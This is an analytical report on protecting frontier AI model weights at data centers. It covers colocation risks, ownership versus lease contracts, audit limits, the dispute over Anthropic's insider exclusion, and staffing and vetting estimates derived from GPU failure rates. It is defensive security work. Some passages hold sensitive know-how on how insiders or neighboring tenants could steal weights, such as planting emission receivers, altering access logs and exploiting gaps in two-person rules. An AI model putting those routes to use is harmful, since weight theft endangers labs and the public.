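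Labs rarely publish the security terms of their agreements with operators. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has redactions partly to avoid giving attackers too much information about current protections. That is sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether a lab has the right to remove an operator's technician.

### Sharing a building with strangers

Shah and Feldman (2026) argue forcefully against shared buildings in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*. Sara Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Tal Feldman is a law student and former federal AI engineer. They warn that an American company could be training its best models one rack away from a Chinese tenant that has to obey Beijing's intelligence laws.

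In their account, short-term local contractors constantly swap servers in these buildings. A tenant or technician with regular access could "easily bypass" badge doors, cameras and logs to plant a spying device or replace a part. They think the danger is greatest overseas. Chinese and American companies are both looking for space in Southeast Asia, where few buildings have any left and landlords seldom reveal which other tenants share the floor.

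Shah and Feldman report that colocation makes up more than 90% of the world's public data centers but only about a fifth of global computing capacity. Neither figure shows where frontier models run. The largest training clusters fill whole buildings, so a lab is unlikely to train its best model in a rented row beside another tenant's servers.

Shared buildings are a more realistic concern once a model is finished. Companies run finished models in many cities to be near their users, and cloud companies rent some of their space from colocation operators. A copy of the weights in a small rented hall in Singapore is as valuable to a thief as the copy at the main campus.

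The article doesn't identify any lab that has shared a floor with a Chinese company, or any tenant that has tampered with another tenant's servers. Its opening example is a Chinese-owned data facility in Wyoming that US officials shut down in 2024 because they feared surveillance of a nearby nuclear missile base. That case doesn't show that tenants spy on each other.

"Easily" is also too strong, because a neighboring tenant's technician who opened the lab's cage would have no reason to be there, and a camera or door sensor might well catch them. The contractors who swap servers are a risk, but lab-owned buildings have them too. Some of the software flaws the article mentions matter more in a cloud, where customers share machines, than in colocation, where each tenant has its own.

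However, unlike a bribed technician, a neighbor can install its own equipment in its own rack near the lab's servers and run it for years, and the lab has no right to inspect it. A hidden receiver could record electromagnetic emissions the whole time, which would be useful for a side-channel attack on the lab's encryption keys.

American rules offer tenants little help. A January 2025 rule would have restricted where companies could store model weights and required them to use servers separate from those holding other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. In early 2026, the Commerce Department also shelved a draft measure against Chinese equipment in US data centers. Shah and Feldman advise labs to know, at a minimum, who their neighbors are. A lab can avoid having neighbors by leasing a whole building, so it doesn't need to own one for that purpose.

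### What an owner gains

Besides excluding other tenants, an owner can act quickly and put one person in charge. At a partner-run campus, a single repair might involve the lab's hardware lead, the operator's technician, a manufacturer's engineer and a contracted guard, each following a different company's rules. If the engineer arrives with an unapproved laptop, each of the others may assume someone else has checked it. IAPS counts weaknesses in the gaps between vendors among the most urgent to fix.

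An owner also controls the design. IAPS points out that including security features from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later. To reduce visits to the GPU hall, for example, architects can put breakers and coolant valves outside it, provide a workshop with a separate entrance, and leave room for spare servers. A lab that moves into an existing building has to accept most of the layout. But a lab whose partners are building a campus for it can ask for the same features, so the advantage depends more on joining the project early than on owning the site.

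Operators also have different incentives from owners. They usually promise to keep the power and cooling on, and they often charge for remote hands by the hour, so they gain little from reducing repairs and might lose income. An owner can leave some servers idle if it thinks that fewer visits are worth the lost capacity.

If the weights leak, the lab loses far more than the operator does. IAPS argues that private companies underinvest in security because they don't bear all the losses a breach causes society, and it values the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. An operator bears even less of the loss, because contracts commonly limit what it has to pay. Suppose a lab pays $5 million a month and the contract caps the operator's liability at a year's fees. The operator would owe at most $60 million, even if its technician had helped steal a model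 that cost $600 million to develop.

### What an owner doesn't gain

Buying the building removes one company from the chain between the lab and the worker, but the others remain. The lab will probably hire guards, cleaners and extra technicians from the same firms that supply data center operators, and manufacturers will still choose which field engineer to send. If a staffing agency is careless with background checks, a lab that owns its building is exposed to that carelessness too.

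A new owner also lacks experience. Large operators have dealt with lost keys, last-minute substitutes and guests who wander, and they have procedures for each. They can use what they learn at one site to improve the rest. A lab opening its first campus has to write these procedures while recruiting hundreds of people in a tight labor market, often with builders still working next door. Its security is probably weakest in the first year. It can hire experienced managers from an operator, but they will need time to build a team.

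Ownership can also put the engineers and the guards who keep the door records under one company's direction, so a senior manager may be able to arrange a visit and then hide it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, recommends that labs with much more capable AI have controls that would stop even their chief executive from misusing the models. When a separate operator runs the building and keeps its own door records, those records provide some protection against the lab's managers. A lab that owns the building has to recreate this protection by sending copies of its records to someone outside the company, or at least outside the managers' control.

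### What a contract can secure

A lab can get many of the benefits of ownership by leasing a whole building and negotiating strong terms.

| Right in the contract | What the lab gains | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| An up-to-date list of everyone with a badge | It can spot strangers and refuse them entry | An agency sends a substitute for an urgent repair |
| Removal on request, within minutes | The badge stops working while the companies discuss the reason | The person is the only qualified electrician on shift |
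| Live copies of badge and door records | The operator can't quietly change them later | A sensor is missing or switched off |
| Inspections without notice | It sees what staff really do | Guards warn their colleagues when inspectors arrive |
| The same terms for every subcontractor | Agencies and guard firms have the same duties as the operator | A manufacturer refuses to accept them |
| Notice of suspected tampering within hours | It can cancel keys and test the servers | The operator doesn't notice, or delays reporting |

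The lab should word the removal right as a right to keep someone off the site, and leave dismissal decisions to the employer. This limits the risk that a labor board will treat the lab as a joint employer. The operator also needs a promise that it won't pay a penalty if removing an electrician delays a repair, so that it has no financial reason to object to the removal.

Manufacturers will be the hardest to hold to security terms. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that few companies make specialized AI hardware, so buyers have less bargaining power. A lab waiting for a manufacturer's chips may not be able to insist on vetting that manufacturer's engineers.

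A lab that rents an entire building has more influence over the operator than one that rents a cage. But when space is scarce, the operator can find another customer. The lab's threat to leave is also weak, because moving tens of thousands of GPUs would take months and interrupt its work. A contract that offers only a refund or the right to end the lease may therefore be little help when the lab wants a technician removed that day.

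Rights that the lab can exercise by itself are more dependable. The lab could control the locks and sensors for the GPU hall through its own system and staff the hall with its own employees, while the operator runs the power, cooling and outer doors. It could then cancel a person's access to the hall without calling anyone. The operator would still need a way in for fires and leaks, and the lab's system should record each use.

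With this arrangement, a tenant would probably have most of an owner's security inside the hall. It would have less control over the plant rooms and gates, and would have to trust that the operator hadn't kept a second way in. It would also need enough of its own technicians to cover every shift, so it would still face some of a new owner's recruiting problems.

### What audits tell a tenant about the staff

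Most tenants rely on two kinds of outside assessment, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, rather than inspecting an operator themselves. SOC 2 (unrelated to the guard company SOC) is a report by an accounting firm on whether a company's controls meet criteria set by the American accountants' professional body. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

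To test an operator's controls on staff, the auditor might pick some recent hires and look for completed background checks, then pick some people who left and check when their badges stopped working. A Type 2 report lists these tests and any failures, and customers can usually read it if they sign a nondisclosure agreement. The report is better evidence for a tenant than an operator's promise that it screens everyone.

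Small samples can miss problems, however. Suppose 5% of a large workforce never had a background check. An auditor who examines 25 randomly chosen files has about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of finding none of those cases. Even a perfect result shows only that the operator did the checks it had described. If the operator promises only a criminal record search, the auditor won't ask about foreign ties.

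An operator can also leave a service firm's controls out of its SOC 2 report, which auditors call a carve-out. If the operator carves out the guard company, the report contains no tests of how that company screens guards, and the tenant has to ask for separate evidence. The report may also list duties that belong to the tenant, such as telling the operator when a tenant's employee no longer needs access.

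ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside auditor certifies that a company has a suitable system for identifying and handling risks. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year. The standard's list of 93 controls includes staff screening, physical entry and agreements with suppliers, but a company may exclude a control if it can justify doing so.

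Neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 normally gives a tenant the technicians' names or the results of their background checks, and both are more useful for avoiding a careless operator than for finding a spy. A tenant should check that the ISO 27001 certificate covers the right building and ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has chosen.

The Foundation for American Innovation examined both, along with several frameworks from NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. It concluded that the common standards were not designed for AI training, though they work well in the settings they were designed for. Labs and operators therefore have to treat an AI site like a traditional data center or invent their own controls, with no consistent way to prove those controls are good enough.

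Several of the gaps involve things a technician could reach. An attacker who compromises the servers' management controllers can affect a whole cluster. Checkpoints, the saved states of a training run, are also portable copies of the model, and existing standards don't protect them well enough. Standards for ordinary data centers rarely recommend enough protection against eavesdropping on electromagnetic emissions. After a suspected attack, the cost of idle computers makes it harder to decide whether to stop and investigate.

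The Foundation for American Innovation assumed a training site with a single owner and a single tenant, so these gaps would remain if a lab bought its building. The foundation expects other ownership models to complicate the problem further. It recommends starting with NIST's strictest general set of controls and adding requirements for AI hardware. IAPS also found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. The SL5 Task Force's draft is an attempt to provide one.

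In the meantime, a tenant can pay an auditor to answer more specific questions than a standard report covers. For example, the tenant could ask for the name and employer of everyone who opened one of its servers in June, and for proof that each had passed the required checks beforehand.

### Whether Anthropic's promise covers its cloud providers' staff

AI labs also make public promises about how well they protect their weights. When other companies host those weights, it can be unclear whether a promise covers theft by those companies' workers. Anthropic and one of its critics disagreed about this in November 2025.

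The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force applied a set of protections called ASL-3 to Anthropic's more capable models. Anthropic promised that these models would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers covered included corporate espionage teams and internal employees, but not "sophisticated insiders", which the policy defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

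Anthropic had widened this exclusion in May 2025. According to Anthropic (2026), the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought Anthropic was probably breaking its security commitments (*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, 2025). Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in many regions, so he reasoned that many of their data centers must hold Claude's weights. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The team could alter the access logs or redirect Claude's traffic to a different machine. Habryka believed a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

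He also doubted that Anthropic had access to the cameras, or to entry records that the cloud companies couldn't alter. Even with access to the cameras, it would have trouble confirming that they covered the right machines.

Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He didn't consider it especially reckless to host Claude there, but he objected that Anthropic wasn't doing something the policy promised.

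Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud, without exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later told him briefly that the May 2025 change dealt with his concerns.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, replied that the policy didn't cover this scenario. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft. He also thought it natural to count a partner's staff as insiders, and cited a US government page on insider threats that seemed to support him. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. He estimated that the broad definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while readers would expect only 50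 to 100.

Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that most of them worked at Anthropic. He wasn't sure why the policy referred to systems that process weights. His explanation changes the answer for a technician, who may be allowed to open a server but isn't authorized to access the weights on it.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Would the promise cover theft by a cloud company's repair technician? |
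|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people, as Habryka read it | Yes, because the technician is an outsider |
| Anyone with authorized access to the weights, as Karnofsky explained it | Yes, because the technician has no such authorization |
| Anyone with access to systems that process weights, as the policy put it | Probably not, because repairing a server requires access to it |

On any of these readings, the promise didn't cover a technician recruited by a state that was specifically targeting Anthropic, because the policy excluded such operations separately. The readings differ on technicians who steal for money, for a criminal group or for a rival company. Karnofsky guessed that people without authorized access would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but he wasn't confident. By then, researchers had extracted protected data from servers they could open, so the difficulty depends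 a lot on how closely the cloud companies supervise repairs.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In a risk report that month, it again included corporate espionage among the threats it protected against and excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it still defined by their access to systems. Defending against these insiders, it explained, would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The report listed ten notable protections, such as limits on outgoing data and a second employee's approval for access to weights. None of them controls who can enter a GPU hall. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August has a newer section on weight security, so the February definition may not be the company's latest.

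The current policy took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. In it, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections but doesn't define "insider" or mention the staff of companies that host the weights. Anthropic has therefore dropped the disputed wording without settling the dispute. The policy requires a senior official to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. That official could check whether Anthropic has the right to see who repairs its servers, but the policy doesn't require this.

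Anthropic explained the May 2025 exclusion in the policy's change log. It saw the main danger at that level as many people using an unguarded model to help make weapons, and thought this was more likely to happen through bypassing a model's safeguards than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft didn't significantly affect the risk. That argument is reasonable for a small group inside Anthropic but weaker for technicians across three cloud companies, because there are many more of them and Anthropic doesn't choose them.

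Even if Anthropic opened its own campus, any repair technicians supplied by an agency would still have access to systems that process weights. Under the definition in the February report, they would be sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic's promise would not cover them.

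## How the burden grows with the size of the site

Someone has to vet and supervise the people who work in a data center, whoever owns the building. Repairs increase with the number of GPUs, the need for round-the-clock supervision increases with the number of halls, and construction brings in thousands of people at once. A lab that can manage an ordinary week with a few dozen vetted staff might still not realistically be able to escort everyone during an upgrade.

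### How many failures need a visit

Meta published the best-known failure figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A training job on up to 16,384 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about 0.17 times per GPU per year. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the stops. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses almost the same rate, one failure per H100 GPU every 50,000 hours.

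Newer figures vary more. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It also estimates that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, which implies a rate per server nearly three times as high. *From Detection to Recovery* lists 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, a tool for comparing cloud providers, assumes 149 to 249 interruptions a month on 5,184 GPUs.

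These sources count interruptions to a job, but a security team needs to know how often a person has to touch a machine. Meta tracks a "hardware-swap rate" for its GPUs, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), but companies seldom publish such rates. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) provides the closest substitute, reporting that about 2% of IBM's servers crashed each month over two years, and 5% in the worst case. IBM had to remove each failed system, and the vendor usually fixed or replaced it.

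| Source | What the figure counts | Rate per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Servers that crashed and needed repair or replacement | 0.03 on average, 0.075 at worst |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions on about 32,000 GPUs | 0.10 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Unexpected interruptions on up to 16,384 GPUs | 0.17 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | Failures on 504 GPUs | 0.22 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Estimated failures on 100,000 GPUs | 0.29 |
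| SemiAnalysis | Interruptions assumed in a calculator | 0.35 to 0.58 |

The IBM rate and the lower Salpekar rate assume eight GPUs per server. IBM's figure leaves out faults that didn't crash the server, so IBM's true repair rate was higher.

Many interruptions end without anyone entering the hall. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two estimates of the share of failures resolved by restarting on the same hardware: 22.7% in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. In the B200 cluster, 10 of the 17 failures had error codes for which Nvidia recommends restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server, all of which software can do remotely. If only the other seven needed a technician, the cluster had about 0.09 visits per GPU per year.

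A few bad machines also cause many of the interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted calculations to seven servers. In the B200 cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Repairing or retiring one such machine can prevent many failures.

Software faults inflate the counts further. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents in three months, only 123 of them disk faults or unavailable GPUs. The largest category, errors in the software that runs programs on Nvidia's chips, can be caused by either hardware or software. ByteDance's system also removes whole groups of suspect machines to save time, so a removed machine isn't necessarily broken.

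Meta's 2024 team needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. That count greatly understates the number of repairs, because software can restart a job long before anyone fixes the broken server.

Cable repairs add some visits. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month. With one such link per GPU, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have nearly 700 failed links a year. That is far fewer than 10,000 GPU-related visits, but a crew fixing a link has a reason to handle the fiber that carries the lab's data.

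New equipment needs more attention. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% after engineers dealt with recurring faults. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that in a cluster of about 2,000 new AI chips, the average time to validate a server before returning it to service fell from 29 hours in the first month to under five in the sixth. A lab should therefore expect repair work to peak just after a site opens, when its own staff are least experienced.

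### From visits to vetted staff

Suppose each GPU leads to 0.1 visits a year and each visit takes 1.5 hours. Two people with the required vetting must be present throughout, either as the repair crew or as escorts for an outside technician. A full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year after holidays, training and sick leave. The number of vetted staff is then:

**vetted staff = GPUs × visits per GPU per year × hours per visit × 2 people ÷ 1,700 hours**

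A site with 100,000 GPUs would need about 18 people for repairs, and one with a million would need about 176. The two-person requirement comes from the SL5 draft. The other inputs are assumptions, although 0.1 visits is close to the rough estimate from the B200 cluster.

| Visits per GPU per year | Hours per visit | Staff for 100,000 GPUs | Staff for 1 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, IBM's average | 1.5 | 5 | 53 |
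| 0.1 | 1.5 | 18 | 176 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 35 | 353 |
| 0.29, if every failure in Meta's higher estimate needs a visit | 1.5 | 51 | 512 |
| 0.29 | 3 | 102 | 1,024 |

The visit rate matters most because its plausible values differ by a factor of about ten. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) points out that the number of interruptions depends on the provider, building, hardware and workload, so a lab should replace 0.1 with a figure from its own repair records as soon as it has them.

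The length of a visit is less uncertain, but it could rise with newer racks. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that the copper backplane connecting the GPUs in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks was still unreliable and that the tools for diagnosing it were poor. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors*, such faults could take hours to isolate and fix. Nvidia has had more than a year since August 2025 to improve this, so three hours is probably too high an estimate for a typical repair today.

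People also enter halls for routine cleaning and inspections. If a site has 20 halls and cleaners spend four hours a week in each, supervising them takes about five people. Supervising a daily half-hour inspection of the cooling pipes in every hall takes another four. Together, these visits raise the number of people needed by half, from 18 for repairs alone to about 27.

The formula also assumes that work arrives steadily enough to keep everyone busy. A site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 27 repair visits a day, with an average of 1.7 in progress at any moment. If failures occur at random and the lab wants to start almost every repair immediately, it needs about four pairs on duty, which would be enough about 97% of the time.

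Keeping one pair on duty day and night takes 10.3 people, because two people for 8,760 hours a year is 17,520 hours of work. Four pairs take about 41 people, more than twice the 18 that the formula gives. A site with a million GPUs would need about 25 pairs, or 258 people. That is less than one and a half times the formula's result, because staff at larger sites spend less of their time waiting for work. A lab that saves its repairs for scheduled daytime windows can stay close to the formula at any size.

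### A pair in every hall

The SL5 draft requires two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone "at all times". The rule may apply only when someone is inside, in which case an empty, locked hall needs nobody. If instead every hall must always have two people in it, 20 halls would need about 206 vetted staff.

With 100,000 GPUs spread across those 20 halls, each pair would spend only about 9% of its time on repairs. Repairs alone would fully occupy a pair only above about 58,000 GPUs per hall, so a hall would need the same ten people whether it held 5,000 GPUs or 50,000. Staffing therefore depends far more on the number of halls than on the number of GPUs.

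A lab could reduce the number of posts by building fewer, larger halls, but anyone who entered one would be near more machines. It could also leave halls unstaffed and send pairs of people from a central room when something breaks. The second option seems better for most sites because people posted in a hall are potential insiders themselves, but it depends on sensors and locks that can protect an unstaffed hall.

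Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each vetted employee costs $150,000 a year, 206 of them would cost about $31 million a year. Patel and Nishball put the full capital cost of one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks at about $3.9 million, so 100,000 GPUs would cost about $5.4 billion. The staff would cost less than 0.6% of that each year.

### Installation and construction

Installation requires as many visits in a few weeks as ordinary work does in years. A site with 100,000 GPUs has about 1,400 racks of 72 GPUs each. If installing and cabling each rack takes 40 hours in the hall, and the lab wants the work done in eight weeks, it needs about 212 installers. Giving each installer two escorts would take about 425 vetted people, more than 20 times as many as ordinary repair work requires.

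If each pair watched five installers, the lab would need only 85 escorts, but supervision would be much weaker. The lab also needs these escorts for only two months, and it can't easily hire and vet people for such a short job.

For a new hall, the lab can avoid much of this by treating installation as part of the supply chain. Before the weights arrive, an installer has nothing to steal except hardware, so the lab can concentrate on searching for hidden devices once the crew has left. An upgrade is harder if new racks go in beside old ones that are still running. The lab could use the same approach if it emptied the whole hall first, but GPUs would sit idle.

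Builders are too numerous to escort individually. Large data center projects employ 1,500 to 3,000 workers during their busiest phases, and some employ up to 4,000, according to ThinkSet's *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). Even with one pair of escorts for every five builders, 3,000 builders would need 1,200 escorts at once.

ThinkSet also reports that US projects are short of electricians, plumbers and commissioning managers, and that retirements are outpacing new apprentices. Strict vetting would further reduce the number of available workers. A project that rejected one electrician in ten would probably finish later, and each month of delay leaves billions of dollars' worth of computers with no building to house them. The people responsible for the schedule would therefore have a strong reason to ask for exceptions to the vetting.

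### The chance of admitting at least one hostile person

Each additional worker raises the chance that the site admits someone hostile. If each has an independent probability p of being hostile, the chance that at least one of n workers is hostile is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows p for data center workers, so the table uses three illustrative values. The lowest is the share of spies among workers who passed the hypothetical background check that caught 80% of spies.

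| People admitted | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 47,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 19% |

If 1 in 10,000 people is hostile, a permanent team of 200 is fairly safe, but the nearly 10,000 people who helped build the first Fairwater building would more likely than not have included someone hostile. Better vetting helps at every size but can't fully make up for a large workforce, since 5,000 well-vetted people still carry more risk than 200 unvetted people.

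Turnover raises n even if the number of jobs stays the same. Suppose a site has 200 jobs and runs for five years, with p at 1 in 10,000.

| Average stay | Different people over five years | Chance that at least one was hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 300 | 3% |
| 4 years | 450 | 4% |
| 2 years | 700 | 7% |
| 3 months | 4,200 | 34% |

On any given day, all four sites have the same 2% chance that a hostile worker is among the 200 present. A spy on a three-month contract also has less time to act, but many of the attacks a technician could carry out take minutes, so a short stay reduces the risk only modestly. Over five years, staffing a site with three-month contracts exposes it to almost as many strangers as a large construction crew does.

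The formula's weakest assumption is that each worker's loyalty is independent of everyone else's. States choose their targets, so spies may be concentrated at a few sites. If many sites have 5,000 workers each, with an average of one spy for every two sites, and the spies are scattered at random, 39% of sites have at least one. If a state instead places five spies at one site in every ten, the average is the same but only 10% of sites have any. The formula then overstates the risk at most sites and greatly understates it at the targeted ones.

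Two-person integrity offers much less protection against insiders placed by the same state than against spies who turn up independently. If each worker independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a spy, a team of 206 has only about a 0.02% chance of containing two or more, so a rule that requires collusion looks very strong. But if a state has placed five people on that team, and workers are paired at random across 20 two-person posts and three shifts a day, two of the five would be alone together about once every five weeks.

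Thiergart and colleagues design their standard against operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with budgets of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could afford to send several applicants. If vetting catches 80% of trained agents and the lab makes offers to five of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 67%. That chance doesn't depend on the size of the workforce, although a large site with constant vacancies gives the attacker more openings.

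The state can also recruit people after they start work, so p isn't fixed when the lab issues a badge. A larger workforce gives a recruiter more people to study and more chances to find one who will agree.

### How nuclear plants, airports and embassies manage it

American nuclear plants have long vetted large temporary workforces. A reactor usually shuts down for refueling every 18 to 24 months, and the plant often brings in around a thousand extra workers for about a month. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, anyone entering the protected area unescorted must first pass checks of identity, employment, credit, reputation and criminal history, plus a psychological assessment and drug and alcohol tests. Staff must report worrying behavior by colleagues, and the plant repeats some checks within five years.

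The plants also share access records through an industry database. An electrician who travels from one refueling to the next doesn't have to repeat every check, and a plant can see whether another has denied the person access. No similar system seems to exist for data center technicians, so someone whom one lab removes could get work at another through a different agency. A shared database would probably shorten vetting more than anything a single lab could do. It would need strict rules on accuracy and appeals, because one mistaken entry could end a technician's career.

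Screening at nuclear plants has still cleared people who may have posed a threat. In 2010, authorities in Yemen arrested an American on suspicion of belonging to al-Qaeda. He had passed the checks at several US nuclear plants and worked there as a contract laborer between 2002 and 2008. No evidence emerged that he had harmed a plant, and he may have become radical only after he was screened.

In a more damaging case in August 2014, somebody at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor drained the turbine's lubricating oil. The turbine overheated, and the reactor stayed shut for about four months. Investigators treated it as sabotage by an insider but didn't publicly identify a culprit. Nuclear plants keep careful records of who enters, but those records weren't enough to find one person among the many with legitimate access.

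Airports vet far more people but examine each one less thoroughly. In 2015 about 900,000 workers had access to the secure areas of US airports. They were checked for certain crimes using their fingerprints and compared against government terrorism records. Government fees for such checks are usually tens of dollars per person, so airports can afford to check everyone, including baggage handlers and shop staff.

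That year the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that screening had missed 73 aviation workers, about 1 in 12,000, with terrorism-related codes in government records, because the screening agency didn't receive all the codes. This rate happens to be close to the illustrative p of 1 in 10,000, but a code doesn't prove that someone is hostile, and terrorism is a different problem from espionage.

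Airport badges have also failed to prevent ordinary crime. In 2014 investigators found that a baggage handler in Atlanta had been carrying guns around the security checkpoints and giving them to a passenger, who flew them to New York. The 2026 audit of airport badges found that some workers had received badges before their checks were complete, so the rules of even a simple system are hard to apply to a workforce this large.

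The American embassy in Moscow is the best-known failure in secure construction. Soviet workers made concrete sections of the building away from the site, where Americans couldn't watch them, and hid listening devices inside. The United States stopped construction in 1985. American workers with security clearances eventually replaced the top floors, using materials from the United States, at a cost of about $240 million. The building opened in 2000, more than 20 years after work began.

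Since then, the US government has written ICD 705, a detailed set of rules for building rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The SL5 draft adapts these rules for AI. In high-threat countries, the ICD 705 rules call for cleared Americans to do sensitive work and for trained observers to watch other builders. Inside the United States, they generally don't require a clearance for every builder. The government relies instead on American companies and workers, a site security plan, a manager who enforces it, and inspections.

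That is a useful precedent for AI campuses because it suggests that even governments don't try to get security clearances for whole construction crews at home. A Top Secret investigation costs the US government more than $5,000, so investigating 3,000 builders would cost over $15 million. A lab could afford that, but it couldn't find 3,000 electricians, welders and pipefitters willing to wait months for the result, and it has no right to request the investigations anyway.

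### Which limit comes first

The burden depends on both the level of protection and the size of the site. At SL3, a lab can probably use ordinary background checks and escort only visitors. Those checks take days and cost little, so even at a million GPUs, a shortage of skilled technicians is likely to slow the lab down before its security rules do. At SL4, a lab might add deeper vetting and require people to work on open servers in pairs. For 100,000 GPUs, that would take roughly 41 people on duty rosters, which seems manageable if the lab starts early.

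The first problem at SL5 is time. The task force wants labs to be able to reach this level within six months of deciding to. A Secret clearance takes longer than that from start to finish, and nobody has yet shown that a faster private process works against trained agents. Even a site with one hall and ten staff to vet would miss the deadline if it started vetting only after the decision.

| SL5 site | Vetted staff | First limit in normal operation |
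|---|---|---|
| 1 hall, 5,000 GPUs | About 10 | Vetting time |
| 20 halls, 100,000 GPUs | 41 with shared pairs, 206 with a pair in each hall | Vetting time, then the supply of suitable people |
| 200 halls, 1 million GPUs | 258 with shared pairs, 2,061 with a pair in each hall | Supply of suitable people |

Hiring enough technicians becomes a serious problem at around 20 halls if each hall must have its own pair. A site that size needs a team of 206, and if people stay two years on average, the lab must hire about 103 replacements a year. If one candidate in four is qualified, accepts the intrusive conditions and passes vetting, the lab has to find more than 400 candidates a year. For 200 halls it would need over 4,000, in a market already short of technicians. If halls share pairs, the site can grow several times larger before it reaches this limit.

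The chance of a bad hire sets a different kind of limit, because the lab can't tell when it has passed that limit. If each worker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hostile, a lab that accepts at most a 5% chance of admitting a hostile worker can admit about 510 people over the site's life. A permanent team with shared pairs stays below that number at 100,000 GPUs. A team of 206 whose members each stay two years passes it in about three years, and a construction crew passes it almost immediately.

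Escort hours for routine repairs are unlikely to limit a lab at any site size now planned, but they become the first constraint when crews install or upgrade equipment in halls that hold model weights. With several hundred installers inside, the lab must either supervise them weakly or shut down the hall. It is usually safer to remove the weights, let the crew work, and inspect everything before the weights return.

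A lab could also keep its most valuable weights in fewer halls and run less sensitive work elsewhere. The SL5 draft separates the systems that handle weights directly from those used for experiments, but it places both in Red Zones, so this division doesn't reduce the number of vetted staff. To reduce that number, a lab would have to move some work out of the Red Zones completely, with no network path back to its secrets. Keeping two people in each protected hall at all times would take about 103 people for ten halls, compared with 2,061 for all 200.
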